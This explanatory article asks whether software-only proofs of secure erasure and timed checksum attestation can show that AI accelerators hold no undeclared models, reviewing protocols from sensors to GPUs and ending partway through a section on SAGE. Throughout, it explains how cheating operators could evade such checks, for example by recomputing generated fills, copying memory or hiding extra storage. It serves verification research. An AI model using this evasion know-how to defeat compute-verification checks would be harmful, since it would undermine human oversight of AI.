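# Can software-only checks prove that an AI accelerator holds nothing hidden?

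## What has to be proved, and why anyone wants the proof

Proofs of secure erasure and software attestation establish what a computer holds from its responses to challenges, without relying on any secure component inside it. A proof of secure erasure shows that a device has overwritten its memory, and software attestation shows which code a device is running. Researchers developed both largely for small, cheap devices such as sensors, which often lack security hardware. More recently, some have asked whether they would also work on AI accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that companies use to train and run large AI models.

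Suppose an inspector has to check a server full of AI accelerators. The company that runs the server has declared one AI model but has a reason to keep another there. The inspector wants to know that the server holds no unreported model, no unreported change to the declared model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and no unreported program. An operator could cheat by altering the software that runs the model, or by slipping extra inputs into the batches that the chips process for declared work (Cankaya, 2026, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*). Much of the interest in such checks comes from proposals for international agreements on AI. These agreements would need some way to rule out undeclared computing, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

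The *prover* is the party that operates the hardware and must show that it holds nothing hidden. The *verifier* asks the questions and judges the answers. Papers on small devices often use "prover" for the device itself, because there the owner is honest and the danger is malicious software from outside. With an AI server, the owner has the motive to cheat, so here the word covers the company and everything it controls. A *challenge* is an unpredictable question from the verifier, such as a request for the contents of a random memory location. A prover who could predict the questions would keep only the answers and discard everything else. *Remote Attestation*, a tutorial by Asokan and Paverd, requires the prover's evidence to reflect the machine's real condition and to be current.

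The *state* of a device is everything it retains: data, code, settings and firmware (the low-level software inside chips and controllers), in any kind of memory. *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally* (Gligor and Woo, 2019) defines state more narrowly, as the contents of all registers and working memories of the processor, chipset and device controllers at one moment, and leaves disks for a later step. An inspector looking for hidden models must include disks, because a disk is the easiest place to keep one. A *root of trust* is a starting condition known to be clean, on which later guarantees rest. Without one, a verifier who installs approved software on a machine cannot rule out that something beneath that software still controls the machine.

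### Present, running, and alone

A successful check might support any of three claims, and people often confuse them:

- The expected code is present.
- The expected code is running.
- Nothing else is present.

A toy machine shows how they differ. It has 1,000 memory locations, and the approved program takes up 100 of them. The verifier asks for a fingerprint of the program (a short value computed from its contents and a fresh random number, so that the prover cannot have prepared the answer) and gets the right answer. So the program is somewhere in the machine, but the processor may be running something else. The verifier therefore demands a result that only the approved program could deliver in the time allowed, and gets it on time. So the program is also running. Neither test involved the other 900 locations, which could hold an unreported model that stays idle until the inspection ends.

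Asking about the 900 locations does not help much by itself. If they should be empty, the verifier expects only zeros, and the prover can answer "zero" every time without looking, with the hidden model still in place. A more elaborate pattern has the same defect if the prover can compute it on demand. A correct answer shows only that the prover can produce the expected contents, and for anything short and predictable that takes almost no memory. Absence is therefore the hardest of the claims to prove. The verifier can show that some code is present by asking about that code, but to show that nothing else is present it has to leave no room for anything else, so the check must cover every location in the machine.

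Proving that a machine holds nothing hidden does not prove the other claims either. A machine full of random noise holds nothing hidden, but it runs nothing approved. Gligor and Woo require all of the claims together. In their definition, a verifier has established a root of trust when the state contains "all and only" the chosen content and the chosen code begins to run in that state. "All" rules out missing pieces and "only" rules out additions. They argue that earlier attestation protocols mostly checked only the integrity of the software. Those protocols did not need to check the registers, which cannot contain executable code. But a register can still hold a setting that matters. Malware could, for instance, schedule an interrupt before the check begins. The machine would then answer correctly and on time, but the interrupt would fire afterwards and trigger code that corrupts the machine.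 Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, make the same criticism of more recent software-based schemes, which can confirm that code is intact but miss malware elsewhere in the state.

Even a successful proof shows the accelerator's state at only one moment. Francillon, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) warn in *A Minimalist Approach to Remote Attestation* that completing the protocol does not guarantee that the adversary cannot change the device afterwards, nor does it make the whole system trustworthy.

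### Where an AI server keeps data

An AI server stores data in many places of very different sizes. Closest to the arithmetic units are registers and caches, small and very fast memories for the values in use. Nvidia's B200 chip has 126 megabytes of level-2 cache, according to freeCodeCamp's *The Evolution of NVIDIA Blackwell GPU Memory Architecture*. It also has 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is in the same package as the chip and normally holds a model's weights while the model runs. The server's ordinary processors have their own memory, called host memory. Disks hold far more, with 15 terabytes in a system built around Nvidia's GB200, according to *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's post on experiments by the engineering firm Amodo Design. The main board, network cards, disk controllers and accelerators also have small memories for firmware, which keep their contents when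 the power goes off. These are too small for a large model but can hold malware. Gligor and Woo note that malware has turned up in the firmware of network cards, disk controllers and USB controllers, from which it can infect the rest of the machine.

These sizes make the toy example a practical worry. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. If the approved software used 20 of the B200's 192 gigabytes, the remainder would hold two such models, and the disks in the GB200 system would hold about two hundred. A weight update can be far smaller than the model it changes, so a verifier concerned about updates has to look for much smaller gaps.

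### What "software-only" leaves out

A check is *software-only* if the verifier does not have to rely on a secret key inside the prover's machine or on a secure processor that the operator supposedly cannot interfere with. *A Security Framework for Analysis and Design of Software Attestation* (Armknecht, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2013) describes software attestation this way, as relying instead on side effects of computing, such as how long a device takes to do a particular calculation.

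In ordinary hardware attestation, by contrast, the chip signs a report on its own firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how the signing key in Nvidia's H100 derives from identities in the silicon, including a unique key that Nvidia burns into each chip at manufacture. The signature is evidence about the software at launch, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, and its reliability depends on a chain of trust that ends with the manufacturer.

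Software-only schemes still depend on assumptions about hardware. Gligor and Woo's scheme needs a correct specification of the machine and an outside source of true random numbers. Asokan and Paverd point out that a verifier who relies on timing must know the exact hardware configuration. A software-only scheme can also use guards, cameras and direct cables, since these sit outside the chip. Software-only schemes are not necessarily *unconditional*, Gligor and Woo's word for schemes that survive an adversary with unlimited computing power. For example, the scheme in samdorey's post assumes that nobody can find the output of a hash function (a scrambling calculation) without performing the calculation.

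Software attestation uses no secret key to tie an answer to one particular chip, so any machine that can compute the right answer can supply it. For this reason, Francillon and colleagues hold that it is secure only when the verifier communicates directly with the device.

### Why not trust the chip?

Some people would accept that burden because they do not trust the chip's maker, or the maker's government. Gligor and Woo argue that a secret key in a device moves the root of trust to whoever installed the key, and that a supplier in a country whose authorities can compel disclosure cannot guarantee that the key stays secret. The argument is stronger when applied to AI. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes as its worst case a prover made up of a government and all its domestic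 companies acting together. Suppose the prover is American, the verifier is Chinese and the chips are Nvidia's. Then Nvidia, which vouches for the signature, is on the prover's side, and the signed report is about as trustworthy as the prover's own word.

Distrust of this kind already exists between the two countries. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reported that China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chips. The regulator cited unnamed American experts who believed that Nvidia could track its chips and switch them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator also referred to calls in the US Congress for tracking features, which have continued. In November 2026, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are, was a candidate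 for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A government that can order a chipmaker to add one function to its products could order another, and a rival government has reason to take that into account, though none of this is evidence that anyone has forged an attestation report.

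An honest maker can also make insecure hardware. Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security features "mixed at best". They cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a security component with a high certification, and Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. They also grant that some records have improved and that existing features may turn out to be secure enough. Gu and colleagues found most of Nvidia's design closed to outside inspection, which makes its guarantees hard to judge. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that Nvidia explicitly places advanced physical attacks out of scope. That exclusion is reasonable for a customer renting chips in someone else's data centre, but it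 is a much bigger problem for an inspector, because the party under inspection controls the building that houses the chips.

A check that needs only software could in principle run on chips already in use. Flaws in the silicon usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports that Nvidia's signed measurements need a trusted execution environment on data-centre parts, so someone renting a consumer card without special privileges cannot use them.

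Hardware attestation remains more convenient for a verifier who trusts the manufacturer, because the verifier can run it remotely and repeat it at any time. Gligor and Woo accept that cryptographic protocols could establish a root of trust where the risk of relying on third parties is tolerable, provided the protocols meet the other requirements.

### The adversary

In this threat model, the operator controls all the software on the server, including firmware, and may have altered some of the hardware. It wants to cheat without being caught. Monfared and colleagues call this the case of an untrusted host and an untrusted GPU. It is the most adversarial of the four cases they consider, and ordinary remote attestation fails in it.

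Most of the older literature assumes a weaker opponent than the operator of an AI data centre. The adversary in Francillon and colleagues has full control of the processor and can read or rewrite any storage the hardware allows, but cannot install a different processor or add memory. Gligor and Woo's adversary has brief physical access, long enough to corrupt the firmware, and can break any cryptography that rests on computational difficulty, but the machine's specification stays correct. Both assumptions suit an infected sensor or a laptop left in a hotel room. The operator of an AI data centre has a staff of engineers and months alone with the hardware, and adding memory to a server is routine work. Results from embedded devices therefore carry over to accelerators only if something else keeps the hardware as specified. In Cankaya's overview, physical security does this through continuous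 monitoring of who enters the building and what they touch, and inspection of randomly chosen components.

The wish to avoid detection is what makes the problem more tractable. Cankaya borrows the idea of a *covert adversary* from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such an adversary refrains from cheating when

*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the probability of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain. If a hidden model is worth 10 to the operator and exposure would cost 100, any probability of detection above one in ten is enough. Repetition helps the verifier as well. If each attempt independently runs a one-in-ten risk, an operator who cheats twenty times has about an 88% chance of exposure.

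Cankaya raises difficulties with two terms of the inequality. A stray bit flip and an attempt to cheat can look identical, and an operator who can plausibly blame a malfunction faces a much lower *C*. The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful, because an operator can rehearse an attack in private on a replica of the inspected system and use it only after it works reliably, which lowers *p* for every attempt at once. Cankaya replies that the attacker would still have to defeat every layer of defence simultaneously, every time. In that design, memory wiping is one supporting defence, alongside devices that record network traffic, the re-running of randomly chosen workloads and an account of how much computing the chips could have done.

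## Proofs of secure erasure: filling memory with data the verifier can check

To leave no room for anything hidden, the verifier must fill the memory with data that the prover cannot compute on demand, such as random data. This data is called the *fill*, and a simple counting argument shows why it works.

Suppose the memory holds *n* bits and the verifier sends a fill of *n* uniformly random bits. If the prover keeps *t* bits of its own, it has only *n* − *t* bits left to store the fill, and these can take at most 2^(*n*−*t*) different values. Whatever method the prover uses to rebuild the fill, each value leads to one answer, so the prover can return at most 2^(*n*−*t*) of the 2^*n* possible fills correctly. Its chance of returning the right fill is therefore at most 2^(*n*−*t*) / 2^*n* = 2^(−*t*).

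A three-bit memory has eight possible fills. A prover that keeps one bit for itself has two left to store the fill. Those two bits can take only four values, so the prover fails on at least four of the eight fills. Keeping 20 bits cuts its chance of success to about one in a million, and keeping a kilobyte cuts it to 2^(−8000). The argument covers every way of encoding the data, so neither compression nor a faster computer helps the prover, and the argument needs no time limit.

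### The protocol for sensors

In 2010 Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, turned this idea into a protocol for sensors that malware might control. They did not try to find the malware. They proposed to overwrite everything and then install clean software on a device that could no longer hold anything else. Two small routines stay in the sensor's read-only memory: one receives data and writes it, and the other reads data and sends it. The protocol runs as follows:

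1. The verifier sends *n* random bits, and the device writes them over all its writable memory.
2. The device sends the same bits back.
3. The verifier sends the new program.
4. The device acknowledges the program, or returns a hash of it if the connection is prone to errors.

Sending the whole fill back over a slow radio takes a long time, so a shorter reply would be better. A hash of the fill is insecure because a device can update the hash as the data arrives, keeping only a short intermediate value and discarding each piece of the fill after processing it. Perito and Tsudik instead use a *message authentication code* (MAC), a fingerprint that depends on a secret key as well as on the data. The key is the last part of the fill, at least 128 bits long, so the device must store everything else before it can begin the calculation. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) point out in *Empirical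 Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* that the proof of this version is informal and does not specify which properties the MAC needs.

Another variant erases memory and installs new software in one step. The verifier encrypts the software and sends the ciphertext as the fill. The ciphertext looks random to a device without the key, so the device has to store it like any other fill. After the device returns the MAC, the verifier releases the key and the device decrypts the software in place. Security then depends on the cipher as well as the counting argument.

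Perito and Tsudik tested the method on a MicaZ sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory. Sending the data to fill the memory took about 59 seconds, and computing the MAC took between 28 and 95 seconds, depending on the algorithm. The simplest version of their program occupied 11,314 bytes, but the sensor's processor can lock only 4 kilobytes against overwriting. They expected careful optimisation to shrink the program, but the version they timed was too large for the protected memory that their security argument relies on.

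### Checking a random sample

The verifier can save more work by checking only part of the fill. Once the fill is in place, it picks random blocks of memory, and the device answers for those blocks alone. Suppose a fraction *f* of the fill is missing and the prover cannot recover it in time. One random challenge then misses the gap with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* independent challenges catch it with probability

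1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

In Perito and Tsudik's example, a sensor is missing 51 of its 5,120 blocks, and the verifier checks 512. They report a detection probability of 99.94%, but their formula gives about 99.4%.

The same formula applies to an Nvidia H200, which has 141 gigabytes of HBM. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights would displace about half of the fill, and ten challenges would catch it 99.9% of the time. Smaller gaps are harder to catch. If 1 GiB (2^30 bytes) is missing, *f* is about 0.76%, and 1,000 challenges catch it about 99.95% of the time. The same number of challenges would catch a missing 100 MiB only a little over half the time, and a missing 1 MiB 0.74% of the time. Catching a missing 1 MiB as reliably as a missing 1 GiB takes about a million challenges, because the chance of detection depends roughly on the product of *k* and *f*.

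The formula assumes that a cheater drops whole blocks and keeps the others intact. A cheater might instead encode the fill so that every block is slightly damaged, or change what it stores between challenges. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, analyse a protocol of this kind, with a random fill and one random block per challenge, against any prover. They prove that rearranging the memory between challenges does not help, because each challenge is independent of the earlier ones. Their bound for encoded fills is looser than the simple formula, by about one bit per block. With 256-bit blocks, it guarantees that 1,000 challenges catch a missing 1 GiB on the H200 at least 97.6% of the time. A missing 1 MiB amounts to less than one bit per block, so the bound guarantees almost nothing in that case.

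### Sending the fill or generating it

The verifier can send the whole fill over the network or send a short seed from which the machine generates it. Sending the whole fill keeps the counting argument intact but requires more traffic. samdorey estimates that filling the roughly 500 terabytes of storage in a rack of AI servers this way would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. At that speed, filling the HBM of a single H200 would take about three seconds, so generating the fill is useful mainly for disks and slower connections.

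A fill generated from a seed does not have to be sent over the link, but the counting argument no longer protects it. A 256-bit seed can produce at most 2^256 different fills, however long they are, so a prover can keep the 32-byte seed instead of the fill. It can then use the rest of the memory as it likes and compute each block when the verifier asks for it. Perito and Tsudik raised this objection to an earlier scheme that filled sensors' memory from a seed, noting that a malicious device "could trade computation for memory".

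The verifier therefore needs a time limit, but even that is not enough if the generator is simple. Suppose block number *i* is the hash of the seed and *i*. On the server processor that samdorey describes, computing one hash takes about 24 nanoseconds on average, while fetching a block from memory takes about 100. A time limit could not distinguish a prover that stored the blocks from one that recomputed them.

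If each block is the hash of the one before, computing the last block from the seed requires computing every block in between. But the cheater can keep every thousandth block and recompute any missing block with at most 999 hashes. That processor can compute about 40,900 hashes in one millisecond, so with a one-millisecond time limit the cheater could keep only one block in 40,000 and still answer every challenge on time.

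The verifier needs a fill that is quick to generate once from start to finish but slow to patch when any part of it is missing. *Pebbling and Proofs of Work* had already described a way to do this for a large random table that had to resist compression. It gives the table a short description. Anyone can rebuild the table from that description, but not with both little memory and little time.

### Labels that depend on other labels

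The usual way to build in that trade-off is with a *directed acyclic graph*: a set of points, called nodes, joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. Each node gets a *label*, a short string of bits, and a node's label is the hash of its name together with the labels of its parents, the nodes whose arrows lead into it:

*L*(*v*) = *H*(*v*, *L*(*p*₁), …, *L*(*p*_d))

Computing a node's label requires the labels of all its parents. The prover works through the graph, keeps the labels of certain nodes to fill memory, and discards the rest, which it needed only to compute the ones it kept.

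A toy example is a ladder with 1,000 rungs, each with two nodes, A and B. The seed determines the labels on the first rung, and each label above that depends on both labels on the rung below. The prover climbs the ladder and keeps only the top two labels. It can overwrite old labels with new ones along the way, so it never needs room for more than three. Bursuc and colleagues call this property *in-place* construction. It matters because the fill cannot cover any scratch space the honest procedure needs.

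Suppose a cheater keeps the top A and uses the other location for something else. It can answer at once if the verifier asks for A, but to answer for B it needs both labels from rung 999, which depend on both from rung 998, and so on down to the seed. That takes 1,999 hashes, and even with extra processor cores it takes at least 1,000 steps in sequence, because each step needs the result of the one before. Keeping a label from halfway up does not help, because the other label on that rung still depends on everything below. If the cheater cannot compute 1,000 hashes in sequence within the time limit, it fails half of all challenges and survives ten with a probability of about one in a thousand.

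The general condition is usually written *q* < γ, where *q* is the number of hashes the prover can compute within the time limit and γ is the smallest number it needs to recompute a discarded label. With a one-millisecond limit and *q* = 40,900, samdorey takes γ to be 65,536, the next power of two.

Ladders could in principle fill an accelerator, but only very slowly. A ladder with γ above 40,900 requires more than 40,900 hashes for every label that stays in memory, and the H200's HBM holds 4.4 billion 32-byte labels. A practical scheme needs a graph that keeps the long paths but shares the work of building them among many labels.

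### Bursuc and colleagues' graphs

Bursuc and colleagues require the graph to have a strong form of *depth-robustness*. Let *m* be the number of labels that the prover must keep. A graph is (*m*, γ)-depth-robust if, after any *s* < *m* nodes are removed, at least *m* − *s* of the *m* nodes whose labels the prover must keep are still at the end of a path of length γ or more. The ladder is (2, 1000)-depth-robust. Older schemes needed only one long path to survive, but Bursuc and colleagues need many, because the verifier asks for one label at a time and would hardly ever pick a single hard label among millions.

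Removing a node represents storing its label, since a cheater doesn't have to compute a label it has stored. A cheater with room for *s* labels has in effect removed *s* nodes, and at least *m* − *s* of the possible challenges then require γ or more hashes to answer. If *q* < γ, the cheater cannot answer those challenges in time, whatever it stored.

Bursuc and colleagues build their graphs by repeated doubling. The smallest graph is a single node. Each larger graph consists of two copies of the previous one, left and right, with many arrows leading from the left copy into the right. The arrows form *connectors*, networks in which any group of entrances can reach any equally large group of exits along paths that never meet. To cut the right copy off from the left, a cheater would therefore have to store about as many labels as the connector is wide. The labels the prover must keep all lie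 in the right copy. By the time it computes them, it no longer needs the left copy's labels, so it can overwrite them and label the whole graph in place.

For *m* = 2^*k* kept labels, the construction takes about 2(*k*² + *k* + 3) hashes per label. A graph covering all of the H200's HBM has a *k* of about 32 and so needs about 2,100 hashes per label, close to the 2,084 that samdorey reports for 130 GiB. Splitting the memory into separate graphs of 65,536 labels reduces this to 550. Each smaller graph still has a γ of 65,536, so recomputing one missing label takes at least 65,536 hashes in sequence. A ladder that long would need over a hundred times as many hashes per kept label.

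Smaller graphs also reduce the verifier's work. It has to compute the right answers itself, but it needs to build only the graphs it challenges. One graph of 65,536 labels takes about 36 million hashes, a little under a second at samdorey's measured rate, and 1,000 challenges involve at most 1,000 of the roughly 67,000 graphs in the HBM. But finding a missing 1 MiB would take a million challenges, which would involve practically every graph, so the verifier would have to repeat all of the prover's work.

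### How strong the stated bound is

Let *M* be the number of bits that the cheater actually uses for the fill, *w* the length of a label in bits and *r* the number of challenges. Bursuc and colleagues prove that, as long as *q* < γ, the cheater passes with probability at most

(*M*′/*m*)^*r* + 2^(−*w*₀)

The values of *M*′ and *w*₀ depend on the kind of cheater. In the favourable case the cheater never guesses, meaning that it computes only hashes that belong to genuine labels and never gives a wrong answer. Then *w*₀ is simply *w*, and *M*′ is *M*/*w*, the number of whole labels that would fit into the cheater's storage. The bound is nearly the best possible, because a cheater who stores *M*/*w* of the labels achieves it. In an example from Bursuc and colleagues, a device has 100 kilobytes of memory, and the verifier needs 112 challenges to push the chance that malware of 6 kilobytes or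 more survives below one in a thousand.

The proof uses the same counting argument. If a cheater could answer for more labels than its storage could hold, its memory would be a compressed record of the hash function's outputs. The proof treats those outputs as random, and random data cannot be compressed except in rare cases.

If the cheater may hash anything and guess, *w*₀ falls to *w* − log₂ *m* − log₂ *q*, and *M*′ becomes *M*/*w*₀. For an accelerator with 4.4 billion labels of 256 bits and *q* at 40,900, the two logarithms total about 47 bits, so the bound gives no guarantee unless the cheater has displaced more than about 18% of the fill. On an H200 that is 26 gigabytes, enough for a fair-sized model. In the 100-kilobyte example, the same calculation gives no guarantee against the 6 kilobytes of malware.

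This is a weakness of the proof, not an attack. Bursuc and colleagues consider the cheater who never guesses to be plausible and leave closing the gap to future work. But a verifier facing a government cannot assume that its opponent won't guess, so the proved guarantee for that verifier is much weaker than the formula for random sampling suggests.

Bursuc and colleagues also offer a lightweight version that replaces the large graphs with many tiny ones and fixes γ at a small constant such as 16. Each label takes about 46 hashes, whatever the size of the memory. This version is reasonable if the device can compute only a handful of hashes before its answer is due, as they expect of small devices. A server processor that can compute 40,900 hashes in a millisecond would defeat it easily.

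### Other constructions, and what they cost

The graph approach to erasure began soon after Perito and Tsudik's paper. In *One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions*, Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs (2010) designed hash functions that a device cannot compute with less than a certain amount of storage but can compute with slightly more. A correct output is therefore evidence that the device has used the storage, and the verifier does not have to send enough data to fill it. But the work grows with the square of the memory. The H200's 4.4 billion labels would require about 2 × 10^19 hashes, which would take some 15,000 years at 40.9 million hashes a second, or about 15 years with a thousandfold speed-up.

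*Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Karvelas and Kiayias, 2014) reduced the work so that it grows only slightly faster than the size of the memory, but with weaker guarantees. According to Gil-Pons and colleagues, the paper's graph-based scheme provably erases only 1/32 of the memory. On an H200, that would be 4.4 gigabytes, and the proof would not cover the other 137.

*Proofs of space* use the same kind of graph for a different purpose. Pietrzak (2018) describes them as a way for a prover to convince a verifier that it "wastes" a large amount of disk space. Some cryptocurrencies use them in place of proofs of work, which waste computation. A proof of space shows only that the prover has set aside at least a certain amount of storage. The prover may own other disks, and the guaranteed amount may be well below what an honest prover uses. An erasure proof has to account for the whole memory,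 because any part not shown to be filled could hide something. Bursuc and colleagues therefore could not simply reuse the existing graphs.

Gil-Pons and colleagues made the first side-by-side comparison of erasure protocols on real devices. They ran seven protocols on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers, with a laptop about a metre away acting as verifier over Bluetooth. The table gives the results for six of them on the fastest device, using the quickest hash function for each protocol. The seventh, an attempt to speed up Perito and Tsudik's method, took about as long as the original.

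| Protocol | Source of the fill | Share of memory erased | Time for 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | Sent by the verifier | All, without a formal proof | 23.2 s |
| Dziembowski and colleagues | Generated | All | 1.9 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | Generated | 1/32 | 1.3 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random fill | Sent by the verifier | 90% | 29.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, full graph | Generated | 90% | 8.7 s |
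| Bursuc and colleagues, lightweight graph | Generated | 90% | 7.2 s |

The 90% in the last three rows comes from using 71 challenges, which leave a cheater less than one chance in a thousand of passing. Guaranteeing 99% would take hundreds. The method whose computation grows with the square of memory size did very well, because 8 kilobytes is too little memory for that growth to matter much. The two protocols that send the fill were slowest here but among the fastest on the other two microcontrollers, which had a simpler Bluetooth module. The comparison is a poor guide to accelerators, where memory is more than ten million times larger and hashing is far quicker. It also measured only speed. Each program overwrote a fixed array of at most 8 kilobytes, so no run erased a whole device.

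### What an erasure proof takes for granted

All of these calculations depend on the verifier knowing the machine's full memory capacity. If the machine has extra memory, the prover can put the fill in the known part and the hidden model in the rest, and still give every answer correctly and on time. Perito and Tsudik rule this out by assuming that nobody has altered the hardware, and they remark that software attestation is generally impossible otherwise. Even if the hardware is unaltered, the verifier needs a map of the memory, because writing random data to some addresses could have side effects. On their sensor's processor, these include 96 bytes that serve as registers and input-output buffers.

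Schemes that generate the fill also depend on an upper limit to the prover's hashing speed. With *q* at 40,900 and γ at 65,536, a prover that computes a chain of hashes 60% faster than samdorey measured would break the condition. An AI server also contains different kinds of processor, and a fast one might recompute labels for a slow one. The Amodo Design team dealt with this by using one hash function for the GPU's memory and another for the ordinary memory, each faster on its own processor. The proofs also assume that the hash function has no shortcuts.

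*Isolation*, meaning that no other device can help in time, matters for both kinds of fill. Without it, a second machine can store a fill sent over the network, or recompute a generated one, while the machine under inspection keeps its hidden data. Perito and Tsudik assume complete radio silence during the protocol and suggest that the verifier could enforce it by jamming. The proofs by Bursuc and colleagues relax this requirement by allowing a helper that is too far away to answer within the time limit.

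Finally, the fill cannot cover the memory that holds the wiping program. This uncovered memory is called the *residue*. Bursuc and colleagues' prototype took up 3.4 kilobytes, including its working space. The code can be larger than the memory it erases. In Gil-Pons and colleagues' tests, one hash function alone occupied 24.7 kilobytes on a device where the protocol erased 2 kilobytes. On a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, the Amodo Design team wiped more than 1,900 megabytes out of 2 gigabytes. A stripped-down operating system and the wiping program occupied the rest.

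Perito and Tsudik proposed keeping the wiping program in read-only memory, which an attacker can read but not change. They also suggested feeding the program's small working memory into the MAC, since the verifier can predict its contents from the data sent to the device. This works for a sensor whose owner is honest, but when the operator may be cheating, the verifier cannot assume that the memory left unwiped contains only the approved wiping program.

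## Timed checksums: proving which code is running, from sensors to GPUs

Software attestation is one way to check that a device is running the approved wiping program in the memory that an erasure proof doesn't cover. The device computes a checksum of the memory that holds its code, a short value that depends on all the data in that memory. The verifier computes the checksum it expects from its own copy of the approved code and compares the two. A time limit is meant to catch a device that computes the checksum from a clean copy while running other code.

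SWATT, which Seshadri, Perrig and two colleagues published in 2004 for embedded devices, works as follows:

1. The verifier sends a random challenge and starts a clock.
2. The device uses the challenge to generate a pseudo-random sequence of memory addresses.
3. It reads each address in turn and mixes the contents into a running checksum.
4. It returns the final value, and the verifier checks both the value and the time.

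Suppose malware has changed location 537 of the toy machine with 1,000 locations and saved the original contents somewhere else. If the checksum read the memory in order, the malware would have to intervene only once, at location 537. If the order is pseudo-random, the malware has to compare each address with 537 before reading it. Say each read takes 50 clock cycles on an honest device and the comparison adds one. The delay grows with each read, and on a processor that runs a million cycles a second, 100,000 reads take the honest device 5 seconds and the infected one 5.1.

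The device must also make enough reads to cover every memory location. For a memory of *n* words, the chance that some word is still unread after *c* × *n* × ln *n* random reads is at most *n*^(1−*c*). With 1,000 words and *c* = 2, the chance that any word is still unread after about 13,800 reads is at most one in a thousand.

### Why the checksum must be the fastest possible

The verifier expects a cheater to finish late because it must do the honest work plus something extra. This fails if there is a faster way to do the honest work. A cheater with a routine 3% faster than the official one can use the time it saves for deception.

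In *Pioneer* (2005), Seshadri, Luk and colleagues tackled this problem on an ordinary computer with an Intel Pentium 4 Xeon processor. Their checksum covers only a small program called the verification function. If the checksum arrives correct and on time, the verifier concludes that this function is running. The function then computes a hash of the larger program that the verifier wants to run, returns the hash and starts the program. They did not extend the checksum to the larger program because a cheater could skip some of the reads if, for example, that program contained a large area of zeros.

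To make shortcuts hard, the checksum uses very simple instructions, alternating addition with XOR (which compares two numbers bit by bit and outputs 1 where they differ). Changing the order of these steps can change the result. Starting from 5, XOR with 3 gives 6, and adding 2 gives 8. A cheater who adds 3 and 2 first, then XORs 5 with the sum, gets 0. Because each step needs the result of the one before, a cheater cannot reorder the steps or split them among several arithmetic units.

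A fast routine can still leave parts of the processor idle. The Pentium 4 can issue three small operations per clock cycle. If the checksum supplies only two in some cycle, a cheater can add a third without slowing the routine. The routine therefore has to fill every slot. Seshadri and colleagues tested theirs by inserting instructions that do nothing. In some places these did not slow it down, so some slots were still empty. They also had no proof that their routine was the fastest possible, and called finding such a proof an open problem.

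Pioneer includes two other defences. The first deals with interrupts, which could hand control to malware after the check. The checksum includes the processor's status flags, which show whether ordinary interrupts are off. Most other interrupts and errors make the processor automatically save data to the stack, so Pioneer keeps part of the running checksum there, where the saved data would overwrite it.

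The other defence is against the *memory copy attack*, in which a modified routine computes its checksum over a clean copy of the official one. The checksum therefore has to depend on the running code's location as well as the memory's contents. Pioneer's routine jumps between four blocks in an order that depends on the checksum so far, and includes every jump address in the checksum. A cheater who has moved or enlarged the blocks must convert the addresses back and forth.

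Seshadri and colleagues implemented the cheapest such attack they could find, which needed two extra instructions and cost only 0.6 clock cycles per round. They then calculated how many rounds would expose it. Let *a* be the most time a cheater could gain elsewhere, for instance through a faster network, *c* the clock speed and *o* the extra cycles per round. The number of rounds must then exceed

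*c* × *a* / *o*

With a 2.8 GHz processor and *a* at about 0.25 milliseconds, this comes to roughly 1.2 million rounds. They rounded up and doubled the number to 2.5 million, which took about 49 milliseconds. The attack added about half a millisecond, and the time limit allowed a quarter of a millisecond for the network. In two hours of tests at each of two places on their network, every attacked run exceeded the time limit, as did 5 of 60 honest runs at one of the places.

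These results hold for one attack on one processor. Seshadri and colleagues describe another attack that their implementation did not stop, which manipulates address translation so that the same address leads to a clean copy when the processor reads data and to a modified copy when it fetches instructions. Doku and Dinda call SWATT and Pioneer "largely heuristic" because neither comes with a lower bound on the work a cheater must do. Gligor and Woo later proved such bounds for a different kind of checksum. Other researchers attacked SWATT.

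Pioneer's test application looks for rootkits, malware that hides inside an operating system, by hashing the Linux kernel's code every five seconds. It caught the only publicly known rootkit for that version of the kernel and slowed other work by 1.5% to 3.2%. But it did not check the kernel's changeable data or the registers, so a rootkit could still hide in that data. Malware could also remove itself when a challenge arrived.

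### SAGE: filling a GPU with a checksum

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022; revised conference version 2023) applied the method to Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU. A GPU is harder to check this way than a single processor because the checksum has to keep many more units busy. The A100 has 108 multiprocessors, each running threads in groups of 32 called *warps*. If the checksum left even one multiprocessor free, a cheater could use it to prepare a forged answer.

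The verifier runs on the server's ordinary processor, inside an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area that the operating system supposedly cannot read or change. An outside party checks the enclave first. The enclave then loads a verification function onto the GPU, sends it one challenge for each multiprocessor and times the reply. Because the verifier and the GPU are in the same machine, the delay between them is only about 500 nanoseconds.

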